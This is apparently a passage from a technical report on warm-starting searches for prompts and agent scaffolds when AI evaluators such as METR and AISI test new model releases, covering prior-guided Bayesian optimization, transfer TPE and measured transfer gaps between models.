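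One application was finding fast execution plans for database queries. Zeng and colleagues took the best of 50 proposals for each of about a hundred held-out queries and added up the running times. The total was 87.8 seconds after training on 50 past problems, 78.2 after 1,138 and 63.7 after 1,426. With the largest training set, the proposals alone were better than the final results of cold-start searches allowed 4,000 tests. A rival method, which shared one Gaussian process across problems, stopped improving after about 20 problems. The quality of the old solutions mattered more than their number. When Zeng and colleagues replaced older solutions with newer, better ones but kept the amount of data at the 1,138-problem level, the total was 64.0 seconds, close to the result with 1,426 problems.

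An evaluator with results for five models on twenty benchmarks has 100 problems, which is near the bottom of that scale. BOLT also needs the same search space for every problem, and a description of each problem that distinguishes it from the others. A new model's documentation might serve as the description, but the fine-tuned model would still have learned only from configurations that suited earlier versions.

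### Narrowing the ranges

Narrowing the search space affects every test, while starting points affect only the first few. Perrone and colleagues, whose method Bai and colleagues also describe, limit the search to the smallest box that contains the best configuration of every source problem. For each numerical setting, the new search covers the range from the lowest of these earlier optima to the highest.

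Such a box can easily miss the new optimum. Suppose there is no trend, so the new best value of a setting is equally likely to fall at any place in the order of the K old ones. It lies outside the box if it is the highest or lowest of all K + 1 values, which has probability 2/(K + 1), or 40% with four source versions. With four independent settings, the probability that the new optimum lies inside the box is only 0.6⁴, or 13%. Missing the optimum may do little harm if scores change little just beyond the edge.

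The problem is worse when the best setting keeps moving in one direction from model to model. If the best token budgets for three successive models were 2, 5 and 10 million, a search range based on them would end at 10 million, well below the 30 million or more that AISI's simulated network attack required.

Wistuba and colleagues prune the search space more selectively. They find the source problems whose rankings of the tested configurations are closest to the target's, then remove a small region around each configuration that those sources predict to be least promising. Configurations that differ in a categorical setting count as infinitely far apart, so removing a configuration with one scaffold does not remove similar configurations with other scaffolds.

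### A prior that fades

A narrowed range amounts to giving everything outside it a probability of zero for the whole search. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, proposed a softer rule. The user supplies a prior π(x), the probability that x is the best configuration, and the search multiplies the acquisition value by a power of it:

a_n(x) = a(x) · π(x)^(β/n)

Here a(x) is the ordinary acquisition value, n is the number of the current test, and β represents the user's confidence. The exponent shrinks as tests accumulate, so π(x)^(β/n) approaches 1 for every configuration and the search becomes a cold start. This works only if π(x) is above zero everywhere, because zero to any positive power is zero.

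The usual acquisition rule for πBO is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the best score so far, counting anything lower as zero. Suppose the prior gives 0.8 to configuration A, which uses the old scaffold, and 0.1 to B, which uses a new one. The surrogate model predicts an expected improvement of 1 point for A and 4 points for B. B ranks higher once 4 exceeds 8^(β/n), that is, once n is greater than β · ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5β. Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of tests, so in a search of 50 tests β is 5 and B overtakes A at the eighth test. (In practice it may happen sooner, because testing A or its neighbours usually lowers A's expected improvement.)

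For expected improvement, Hvarfner and colleagues prove that the worst-case shortfall at test n is at most C_n times that of the ordinary rule, with

C_n = (max π / min π)^(β/n)

C_n tends to 1, so a wrong prior does not harm the long-run rate at which the search approaches the optimum. The guarantee for a short search is much weaker. If the most favoured configuration has 100 times the prior probability of the least favoured, a search of 50 tests gives these values:

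| Test n | C_n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1.6 |

During the first ten tests, then, the theorem offers an evaluator almost no protection.

For two image-processing tasks, Hvarfner and colleagues centred the prior on publicly available default settings that the original developers had tuned. An evaluator with a previous winner is in a similar position. On one task, πBO did better after 4 tests than a cold start did after 50, and on the other it was 2.5 times as fast. When given deliberately wrong priors on three other problems, πBO recovered within 100 tests to about the same regret as a search without the prior's continuing influence. On those three problems, using a good prior only to choose a starting point often brought little improvement after the initial tests.

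Later methods try to limit the damage from a wrong prior before it fades. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, let the user add priors during the search, each of which fades from the time it is added. Before accepting a prior, their method samples configurations from it and from the area around the best configuration so far. It rejects the prior if the surrogate model predicts that the prior's configurations are much less promising. The search recovered from deceptive priors without this check when the surrogate was a Gaussian process, but only with it when the surrogate was a random forest, which handles categorical settings well. *DisCoMBO* (2026) presents a more accurate way to detect bad priors. But these checks need results for the target version, so they cannot help with the first tests after a release.

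*HapBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) limits the prior's influence from the start. It rescales π to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the acquisition value by (1 − α) + απ(x), where the trust level α is at most 0.9. Even a configuration with a rescaled prior of 0 therefore keeps at least a tenth of its acquisition value. In the example above, A has a rescaled prior of 1 and B has one of 0.125. With α = 0.5, B's value is 4 × 0.5625 = 2.25 against A's 1, so B ranks first from the start. With α = 0.9, B's value is 4 × 0.2125 = 0.85, so A ranks first. The multiplier does not fade, so the choice of α matters throughout the search.

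This bounded multiplier was more robust to misleading priors than πBO's fading one. For expected improvement without noise, Giroux and colleagues prove that the harm from a prior depends only on its value at the true optimum, so a prior that is accurate at that point does no harm, however wrong it is elsewhere. The bad case for evaluators is therefore a target version whose best configuration earlier versions could not use. Giroux and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading prior can still do worse than none when the budget is small.

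*HapBO* also accepts knowledge in ordinary language, which a language model translates into a formal prior. In an experiment on stimulating the motor cortex of rats, a prior from the language model's own knowledge gave no improvement over a cold start. After the researchers added one informative sentence from an expert, the search matched the cold start's final result using less than half as many tests. An evaluator's written notes on an earlier model could be used in the same way.

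A prior can also describe how well each configuration scores instead of where the optimum is. In *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026) give every configuration a short trial, keep the better half as judged by both the prior and the results, and repeat with longer trials. The search stops early if the evidence is strong enough. Good priors saved up to 80% of the budget, and Hennig and colleagues prove that misleading priors do no worse than no prior. The method assumes that short trials predict long ones. That is often reasonable for training runs, but an agent scaffold that helps only after millions of tokens would look useless in a short trial.

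### Tuning again after the algorithm has changed

The search space stays the same in all these studies. Stoll, Franke and colleagues (2020) come closest to an evaluator's problem in *Hyperparameter Transfer Across Developer Adjustments*, because they let the space change too. They ask how developers who have changed a learning algorithm can use the results of the old search to tune it again.

They sort the changes by their effect on the search space. A homogeneous adjustment, such as new code or new hardware, leaves the space unchanged and can change only the scores. A heterogeneous adjustment adds or removes a setting or values of an existing setting. A model release usually combines both kinds. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, changed both the available tools and the effect of old prompts.

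The cold start in the study is the Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), a widely used search method. It estimates where the better configurations lie and where the worse ones lie, and tests a configuration that is much more typical of the better group. Stoll and colleagues compared it with four ways of using old results:

- Only-optimize-new fixes every shared setting at its best old value and tunes only the settings that did not exist before.
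- Drop-unimportant tunes the new settings and those shared settings that had more than average influence on the old scores. It leaves the rest untuned.
- Best-first makes one test with the best old values and then runs an ordinary TPE search.
- Transfer TPE draws its early tests from a TPE model of the old results.

They built eight benchmarks by making two changes to each of four learning algorithms. A task is one dataset or similar problem on which to tune the algorithm.

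| Algorithm | One change | Another change | Tasks for each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 16 times as many units per layer, twice as many epochs, fixed batch size | Choice of activation function for each layer, different learning-rate schedule | 4 |
| Design of a convolutional network | Average pooling as an extra option for each connection | An extra node, which adds three settings | 3 |
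| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | Four fixed settings become tunable | Four fixed settings get new values | 10 |
| Support vector machine | A different kernel, with its own setting in place of the old kernel's | Wider range for the cost setting | 10 |

The old search had 10, 20 or 40 tests. Stoll and colleagues measured how many tests of the new algorithm each method needed to reach the score that the cold start reached on average after 10, 20 or 40 tests. They repeated every measurement with 100 random seeds and stopped any run after 400 tests. A speedup of 2 means that a method needed half as many tests as the cold start.

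| Tests in old search | Target: cold start's average after | Best-first | Transfer TPE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 tests | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 20 tests | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 40 tests | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 10 tests | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 20 tests | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 40 tests | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 10 tests | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 20 tests | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
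| 40 | 40 tests | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Best-first, which uses a single well-chosen test, was on average 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as the cold start. Transfer TPE, which models all the old results, was on average only 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast.

The speedup shrinks as the target rises. After an old search of 40 tests, best-first reached the cold start's 10-test score in about 4 tests and its 40-test score in about 25. The number of tests saved grew from about 6 to 15, but the percentage saved fell from about 60% to under 40%. This is probably because the old winner is often good enough for an easy target, while reaching a harder one requires testing the new algorithm to find improvements. An evaluator wants the maximum, which is a harder target than any in the table, so the speedup in an evaluation is probably smaller than these ratios.

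The speedup also grows with the size of the old search. For the hardest target, best-first was 1.2 times as fast after 10 old tests and 1.6 times as fast after 40. If evaluators warm-start release after release and use the speedup to shorten each search, the next search has fewer old results to draw on and speeds up less. Pooling results from several versions might offset this, but Stoll and colleagues studied only a single step from one search to the next.

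Only-optimize-new and drop-unimportant did so badly that Stoll and colleagues could not compute a meaningful speedup for them. Both failed to reach the cold start's score in a large share of runs, even with ten times as many tests. The cold start, best-first and transfer TPE had failure rates between 0 and 6%. On four of the eight benchmarks, the change added no new setting, so only-optimize-new had nothing to tune. It kept the old winner, so its shortfall on those benchmarks equals the transfer gap.

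Dropping unimportant settings is risky, even though it sounds more careful, because a setting's importance depends on the other settings. AlphaGo's developers used importance statistics in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied by 45 points between effort levels under the Standard scaffold but by only 3 points under the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who searched only with the Provider Adapter could have concluded that effort hardly matters, frozen it at "low", and then measured 17.5% instead of 62.7% after switching to the Standard scaffold. The rule in the study also freezes at least one setting almost every time, because some setting is below the average importance unless all are equally important.

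### How transfer TPE samples new options

A model of old results contains nothing about a value that did not exist before. Left to itself, it would keep proposing the old values. Transfer TPE prevents this by building new values into its early tests:

1. Discard old results that use values no longer available, and ignore settings that no longer exist.
2. Fit a TPE model to what remains, and draw values for the shared settings from it.
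3. For each shared setting with an added range, replace the drawn value by a random one from the added range with probability p, the added range's share of the new total range.
4. Draw values for entirely new settings at random.
5. After 2(d + 1) tests, where d is the number of settings in the new search, switch to a TPE model of the new results alone.

A fixed fraction of tests, for example one in three, also uses completely random configurations throughout the search. Until the switch, each added range therefore has probability p of appearing in any given test, regardless of the old results.

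Suppose an evaluator has six settings, and a release adds a fifth set of tools to the existing four. Then a random test has a probability p = 1/5 of using the new tools, and the early phase lasts 14 tests. On average, 2.8 of those tests use the new tools, and there is about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) that none do. After the early phase, only the third of tests chosen at random is sure to keep trying the new tools, which averages one in 15 of all tests.

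The guarantee covers each added range separately. A new capability might appear only when the model has both the new tools and a new, longer budget. If each has p = 1/5, a test combines them with probability 1/25, and the chance that at least one of the 14 tests does so is only 44%. Except in the fully random tests, any shared setting that isn't replaced also comes from the old model, so the new tools will mostly run with prompts and budgets that suited the old tools.

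The probability p also depends on how the evaluator measures a range. If the token budget's range is extended from 1–10 million to 1–100 million, the new part has a probability of 50% on a logarithmic scale and 91% on a linear one. For categories, p depends on how the evaluator lists the options. A new scaffold added to four existing ones is one option among five, or three among seven if the evaluator lists three variants of it.

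### What would have to hold for scaffolds

Stoll and colleagues studied hyperparameters. Their benchmarks have two to nine settings in the new search, and none involves a prompt, an agent or a scaffold. The speedups would apply to testing a new AI model only if several conditions held.

The best setting from the earlier version has to run on the target version and have the same effect there. A numerical setting such as a learning rate keeps its meaning when the algorithm changes, even if its best value shifts, but a prompt may not. For example, the instruction not to deliberate no longer reliably works on Fable 5.2.

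Good configurations must also remain fairly good for the new version. In most of the benchmarks, developers changed one part of an algorithm and kept the rest, whereas a release can change how the model responds to every prompt and tool at once. The old search must have found a configuration that was really better than the others. If the source version scored close to zero with every scaffold, its "best" configuration was largely luck. Best-first then wastes one test, but freezing a setting or narrowing a range restricts the whole search for no good reason.

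The search space also needs a usable description. Transfer TPE requires a list of settings and a size for every added range. A scaffold is a program, and developers can rewrite it in ways that no existing list covers. The evaluator can add a new scaffold as a category once developers have written it, but no sampling rule will propose one that nobody has thought of.

Finally, the study counts tests, which is a fair measure of cost only if tests cost about the same, and the cost of agent runs varies. If the old version's best configuration uses 2 million tokens per run and the new version's uses 50 million, a warm start that skips ten 2-million-token runs saves 20 million tokens, less than half of what one run of the new best configuration uses.

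## How evaluators reuse scaffolds from earlier models

Evaluators already warm-start their searches, but mostly by habit and without a surrogate model. They run the new model in a scaffold that suited an earlier one, read the failures and fix whatever looks broken. METR's publications show how this works because they name the scaffolds and sometimes compare them.

### METR's scaffolds from GPT-3 to GPT-5

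Kwa and colleagues measured the time horizons of 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. METR had evaluated most of them before, so the team could reuse its scaffolds. (METR's main figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, whereas AISI's figure for cyber tasks uses 80%.)

An appendix lists the scaffold used for each of twelve models. Ten of them, including GPT-3, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran in a basic scaffold called modular-public. In this scaffold, the model issues a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit.

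The exceptions were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, which seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. METR developed a scaffold called Triframe for o1-preview, although the appendix lists that model under a closely related scaffold, duet, and only o1 under Triframe itself. Before each action in Triframe:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. It proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, for variety.
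3. It rates all six twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold executes the command with the highest average.

METR later used Triframe for GPT-5. By then METR regarded it as a scaffold for reasoning models in general, though nobody had tuned it for any particular model family.

According to Kwa and colleagues, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received about two to three engineer-weeks of iterative scaffold development, while every other model used the same scaffolding with at most minor changes. They call the results a reasonable lower bound.

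GPT-2 can read too little text at once to work with the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues entered a score of zero for it on the two suites of longer tasks. The assumption is reasonable here, because GPT-3, a far more capable model, had scored zero on those tasks, and leaving out GPT-2's assumed zeros hardly changed the results. But the zeros don't come from actual runs, so evaluators shouldn't give them to a surrogate model as test results.

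Each METR evaluation now includes a short search. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try the new model on a small development set of tasks. They use these tasks to choose among scaffolds such as ReAct (a simple loop much like modular-public), Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the chosen configuration six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in all.

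### The case for reuse

The most obvious saving from reusing a scaffold is staff time. If METR had given the other ten models in the appendix as much attention as o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the work would have taken another 20 to 30 engineer-weeks. Reuse also saves compute. METR allowed Claude Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per run, so testing one more scaffold on the full set could use up to 8 billion tokens.

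Time is also short, especially before a release. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR, and for an unreleased model some of that time is spent dealing with access controls and unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. A scaffold that has already worked on several models makes faults easier to locate, because a new failure is more likely to come from the model or the interface than from the scaffold's code. METR also has too few staff to cover every release. In May 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Spending several more weeks tuning a scaffold for one model could therefore prevent METR from measuring another.

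Evaluators can also account for some of the performance lost to a poorly matched scaffold without running a full search. METR's 2024 guidelines suggest doing some basic elicitation first, then treating the remaining failures differently depending on how easily more elicitation could fix them. The aim is to estimate what a moderate effort would achieve without doing all of that work first.

The strongest argument for reusing a scaffold is that it makes models easier to compare. Golev (2026) writes in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that comparing models is valid when the scaffold is fixed, and that otherwise the effects of model and scaffold mix. This matters most to an evaluator who wants to know how fast capabilities are growing. A METR researcher who helped write the time-horizon paper says that its most important results were the slope of the long-run trend and its extrapolation,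 and that the exact horizon of any one model mattered less. METR reports that error bars for a single model have typically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, but that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the errors are correlated.

METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how errors that affect two models equally cancel when the models are compared. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes rose by the same percentage, so the new model's lead over GPT-5 stayed at roughly 18%.

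METR's risk assessment depended on that comparison. METR judged that the model was on trend, projected the trend forward, and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too low for the dangers it was studying.

A scaffold that holds every model back by the same proportion would leave such a trend intact. Let H_v be the horizon of version v in its best configuration and h_v the horizon that the evaluator measures. Then

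log₂ h_v = log₂ H_v − g_v

where g_v is the loss from imperfect elicitation, counted in doublings. If g_v is the same for every version, h_v and H_v grow at the same rate, and the evaluator gets the right slope without ever finding the best configuration.

But the argument fails if g_v changes over time. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year. If an inherited scaffold does not lower the first model's measured horizon but halves that of a model released a year later, the measured horizon doubles only twice in that year, so the doubling time appears to be six months. Using the same scaffold for every model does not guarantee a constant g_v, because newer models may gain more from features that the old scaffold lacks.

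A constant g_v also wouldn't help an evaluator who needs the level as well as the slope, for example to check whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement that includes nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends scoring every model the same way but doesn't always require the same prompts and settings. These should be the same when the evaluator is testing the effect of a particular prompt, but they may differ when the goal is to find out what each model can do. The guidance leaves most questions about agents to other documents, but this distinction also applies to scaffolds.

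In practice, METR keeps the tasks and the analysis fixed and lets the scaffold vary somewhat. It follows a roughly constant policy of using one of a few general scaffolds and making small repairs.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own scaffolds

Developers put a lot of work into their own coding agents, so METR's general scaffolds might understate what the models can do. METR published a direct check in February 2026. It already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so a researcher measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

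Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a main loop, but the model can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both come with much longer instructions than ReAct or Triframe, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. The researcher added messages showing the model how many tokens it had left and made the scaffolds retry requests that timed out.

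To find faults in the set-up, the researcher read transcripts from tasks where a specialized scaffold did much worse than the general one. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and the researcher rescored those runs. A language model also searched all runs for cheating, and the runs it flagged were reviewed manually.

| Model | General scaffold | Specialized scaffold | Token limit per run | Bootstrap samples won by the specialized scaffold |
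|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

A bootstrap sample is a random redraw of the test results, and the share of samples that a scaffold wins shows how strongly the data favour it. For Opus 4.5, each scaffold won about half the samples. For GPT-5, Triframe won more than half. The difference between the scaffolds was not statistically significant for either model.

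The transcripts show failures that may explain why the specialized scaffolds gained so little. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it several times used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results. People mostly use these products interactively and check the work along the way, whereas METR's agents work alone.

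METR also considered whether the token limit had lowered Claude Code's score, because Opus 4.5's score had not clearly levelled off by the limit of 8 million tokens. Raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

The comparison has other limits. The GPT-5-Codex model might work much better in Codex than GPT-5 does, although the researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon. The adapted versions of both products were still rough, and extra prompting not to give up early might have helped moderately. METR therefore concludes only that the specialized scaffolds make no huge difference for these two models, and a moderate gain could easily have gone unnoticed.

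Earlier checks had given similar results. METR saw no major improvement when it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4 in Claude Code. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, though the tasks were not exactly the same. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse. METR thought this was partly because that scaffold had gone through much less iteration than the usual one.

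That explanation points to a bias in all such checks. The incumbent scaffold has been through many rounds of repair on METR's tasks, while a new one still has unfixed problems, so the comparison reflects the work put into each scaffold as well as its design. If evaluators drop a new scaffold after one poor result, it never receives the same work and the incumbent's advantage grows.

It is uncertain how far METR's result generalises. On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.5 scored far higher in Claude Code than in two other scaffolds. On a private set of coding tasks, *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found no clear average advantage for the developers' own scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. METR's finding holds for its own general scaffolds and tasks, which is what METR needed to know, but it gives other evaluators little reason to ignore Claude Code.

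Newer models also work on much longer tasks. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. A scaffold has far more history to manage on longer tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much worse a model can do when the scaffold discards its reasoning. METR expected to keep repeating the comparison as new models came out, and the longer horizons are a good reason to do so.

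A footnote in the February post says that Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, based on preliminary measurements for which the post gives no figures. These measurements suggest that METR had paired each model with the better of its two general scaffolds, so the check compares a specialized scaffold with one chosen by a small search. An evaluator who had kept Triframe for every reasoning model might have found a larger advantage for Claude Code.

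### What the written protocols ask for

AISI's Science of Evaluations team published its elicitation protocol in July 2025, as a checklist for experiments across AISI's work on cyber security, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. According to AISI's summary, researchers should choose a suitable baseline and a specific type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They should keep test data from leaking into the tuning and allow for differences between tuning and test tasks. They should then find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model can use its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help.

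The checklist also calls for reporting both negative and positive results in a consistent format, so that colleagues do not repeat failed work. AISI leaves the more intuitive parts of elicitation to evolving norms and a working group.

The international guidance from NAAIMES recommends a more detailed record of which settings evaluators tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final configuration. It also recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

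Evaluators who reuse a scaffold also have to keep development tasks separate from the final set across releases. If engineers improved the scaffold two years ago by watching an older model attempt tasks that are now in the final set, the new model's score benefits from that tuning, even if nobody looks at those tasks during the current evaluation. To avoid this, METR develops its scaffolds on tasks outside its main suite.

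The published procedures leave evaluators to judge how much weight to give an earlier model's results. In METR's account of its procedure, staff choose a scaffold and make tweaks. NAAIMES mentions changing prompts by hand or with a language model that optimises them. Neither document, nor AISI's summary of its protocol, describes fitting a statistical model to scores from earlier releases.

The available data would not support much more than reusing scaffolds. HyperBO learns from many configurations of each earlier model, but METR has usually tested only one scaffold for each of the more than 20 models whose time horizons it has published.

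### Reuse as an unstated prior

An evaluator who starts with Triframe because it worked last time is assuming that the best configuration for the new model is close to Triframe. πBO requires the user to state such an assumption and decide how long it should influence the search. Evaluators who reuse a scaffold informally do neither, so the assumption lasts until someone happens to become dissatisfied with the old scaffold, which may never happen.

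The nearest formal method is best-first, which tests the old winner once and then runs an ordinary search. It did far better than freezing the old settings. METR's practice falls somewhere between the two because staff use a development set to look at alternatives, but only at a few existing scaffolds and on a small number of tasks.

Small development sets give the prior a lot of influence. Suppose one scaffold solves 60% of tasks and another 50%, and the evaluator tries each once on 20 tasks. If all the runs are independent and a coin toss settles ties, the worse scaffold wins about one time in four. Letting earlier experience count is sensible when the new evidence is this weak. But if the evaluator doesn't say how much it counted, readers can't tell whether the choice was decided by the new model's own results or its predecessor's.

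Evaluators who reuse a scaffold also assume that they will notice a serious mismatch between it and the new model. Some mismatches are easy to see, such as when the model cannot format its commands. But if the scaffold lacks something that the new model could have used well, the transcript contains no error message, and the run looks like an ordinary failure on a hard task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, on work at AISI, makes the related point that evaluators cannot tell from a pass rate alone how many more tasks a model could solve with further engineering.

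Developers can fill part of this gap, since they know how they trained the model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR obtained an assurance that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. This sharing lets evaluators start from the developer's experience with the target version itself, which may be more useful than scores from earlier models. However, METR had not independently verified the assurance, which covers only what OpenAI had already discovered.

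The published record makes the prior hard to correct, because it consists mostly of winners. Kwa and colleagues name one scaffold for each model in their appendix, and the list shows nothing of the variants that engineers tried and rejected during those two to three weeks. What a later evaluator loses can be worked out with the joint Gaussian process from earlier. Suppose the old and new versions have a correlation of 0.8, scaffold A scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on the old model, and A's score reveals nothing about scaffold B. With κ = 2, A has an upper confidence bound of 2.4 on the new model. B's bound depends on what the record contains:

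| Old result for scaffold B | Predicted new score | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close second (+1.2) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Poor (−2.0) | −1.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| No record | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If scaffold B did badly and nobody recorded the result, a formal search will rank it almost as high as a close second and may repeat the failure. A person is more likely to assume that B was not worth trying, and so to overlook it even if it had narrowly lost. The reason for rejecting a configuration belongs in the record along with its score, because the new model may be strong enough to use a scaffold that the old model was too weak to use.

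Missing results also prevent anyone from checking the prior against past releases. To estimate how well scaffold rankings carry over, an evaluator needs scores for the same scaffolds on successive versions of a model. METR's preliminary remark about Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 compares two scaffolds on two models, but the models come from different developers. With only two scaffolds, the sample correlation must also be +1 or −1 unless there is a tie. Here it is −1, which provides almost no evidence about the true correlation.

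Retesting could supply some of the missing pairs. AISI lists the release of new agent frameworks among its reasons for testing a model again. If evaluators ran the older model in the new framework and kept the scores, they would have an up-to-date estimate for that model. When its successor arrived, they could also directly compare how both versions respond to the same scaffold.

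## Whether prompts and scaffolds tuned for one model work on another

Anyone who reuses a scaffold on a new release assumes that it will suit the new model about as well as it suited the old one. METR's published results contain too few pairs of scores to check this, but researchers who work on automatic tuning have produced relevant data by tuning a prompt or scaffold on one model, running it unchanged on another, and measuring how much of the gain remains. Most of their comparisons are between models from different developers, so the results may not hold for successive releases of one model.

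### The transfer gap

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, define the transfer gap from a source model s to a target model t as

Δ(s → t) = A(t, p_s) − A(t, p_t)

where A(t, p) is the target model's score with prompt p, p_s is the best prompt for the source model, and p_t is the best prompt for the target model. A shortfall comes out negative. With the sign reversed, the gap is the number of points an evaluator misses by reusing the old prompt, or M_t − f_t(x) for the source's best configuration x.

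Their leading example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solves 92.27% of them with a prompt tuned for GPT-4o and 98.37% with a prompt tuned for o3 itself. That 6.1-point gain eliminates most of the remaining failures, which fall from about 13 to about 3.

The formula requires the best prompt for each model, but in practice p_t is only the best prompt that a search found, so the measured gap can be too small. For o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, the search that Wang, Liu and colleagues used found prompts that averaged 68.0% across five coding benchmarks, against 65.1% for the inherited prompt, a gap of 2.9 points. But prompts that they adapted from the source model averaged 70.7%, so the true gap is probably at least 5.6 points. The measured gap could also be too large. They tuned o3's own prompt on 50 questions from HumanEval, so nearly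 a third of the test was also training material, which may have inflated the 98.37%.

The GPT-4o prompt in this example may not have been tuned for GPT-4o at all. The results table that repeats the 92.27% includes a comment that the prompt "can also be viewed as a default prompt". Another target, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, scores 68.70% with GPT-4o's prompt, 68.70% with GPT-5's best prompt, and 68.7% with the default prompt. Three different prompts would be unlikely to produce such close scores, and the simplest explanation is that they are all the same untuned prompt. If so, the 6.1 points measure what tuning for o3 adds to a generic prompt, and they are not evidence about prompts tuned for GPT-4o.

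The difference matters because an evaluator has two questions about an inherited configuration: whether it beats the default, and whether it matches the best that the new model can do. With x₀ for the default configuration, x_s for the source's best and x_t for the target's best, the value of tuning splits into two parts:

f_t(x_t) − f_t(x₀) = [f_t(x_s) − f_t(x₀)] + [f_t(x_t) − f_t(x_s)]

The first bracket is what the inherited configuration adds to the default, and the second is the transfer gap. Measuring both requires three scores on the target model, but many studies report only two.

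Wang, Liu and colleagues report separate results for the default and tuned prompts on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through 80 tasks in a command line. Tuning raised GPT-4o's score from 15% to 18.75%, or from 12 tasks to 15. When they gave the tuned prompt to o3, it did no better than the default. An adapted version of the tuned prompt scored 39% higher, in relative terms, than the unchanged one. On a travel-planning benchmark, o3 produced three acceptable plans out of 180 with the default prompts, one with GPT-4o's tuned prompts and four with adapted ones. The pattern looks similar, but the scores are too close to zero for the differences to be meaningful.

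Tuning on the target model doesn't guarantee a better prompt either. Wang, Liu and colleagues used MIPROv2, a widely used optimizer that searches over instructions and examples with TPE, to tune prompts directly on questions from each of the five coding benchmarks. The tuned prompts averaged 58.5% on o3, compared with 63.5% for the unchanged prompt. On o4-mini they averaged 52.9%, compared with 65.1%, mainly because the score on one benchmark fell from 79% to 16%. An evaluator with a weak search method can therefore get better results by keeping an old prompt.

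### Prompts for chess puzzles

The largest set of prompt transfers comes from chess. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues gave eight models a board position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and asked for the best move (*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, 2026). Each puzzle takes one to five moves and counts as solved only if every move is right. They used six optimizers to tune the prompt for each model on 559 puzzles, starting from one sentence that asks for the best move, and tested on another 559.

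They then ran each model's best prompt unchanged on the other seven models, except GPT-5.6 Luna's, which was the original sentence. The transferred prompt did better than the original sentence in 31 of the 49 pairs, worse in 16 and the same in 2.

Much of the surplus of gains over losses comes from the prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a service that picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text. Jev is among the weakest of the eight models, solving about 7% of the puzzles before tuning. Its prompt helped all seven others, by between 0.18 points (a single puzzle) and 3.10 points. Without Jev's prompt, the count is 24 gains to 16 losses, which is not much better than chance.

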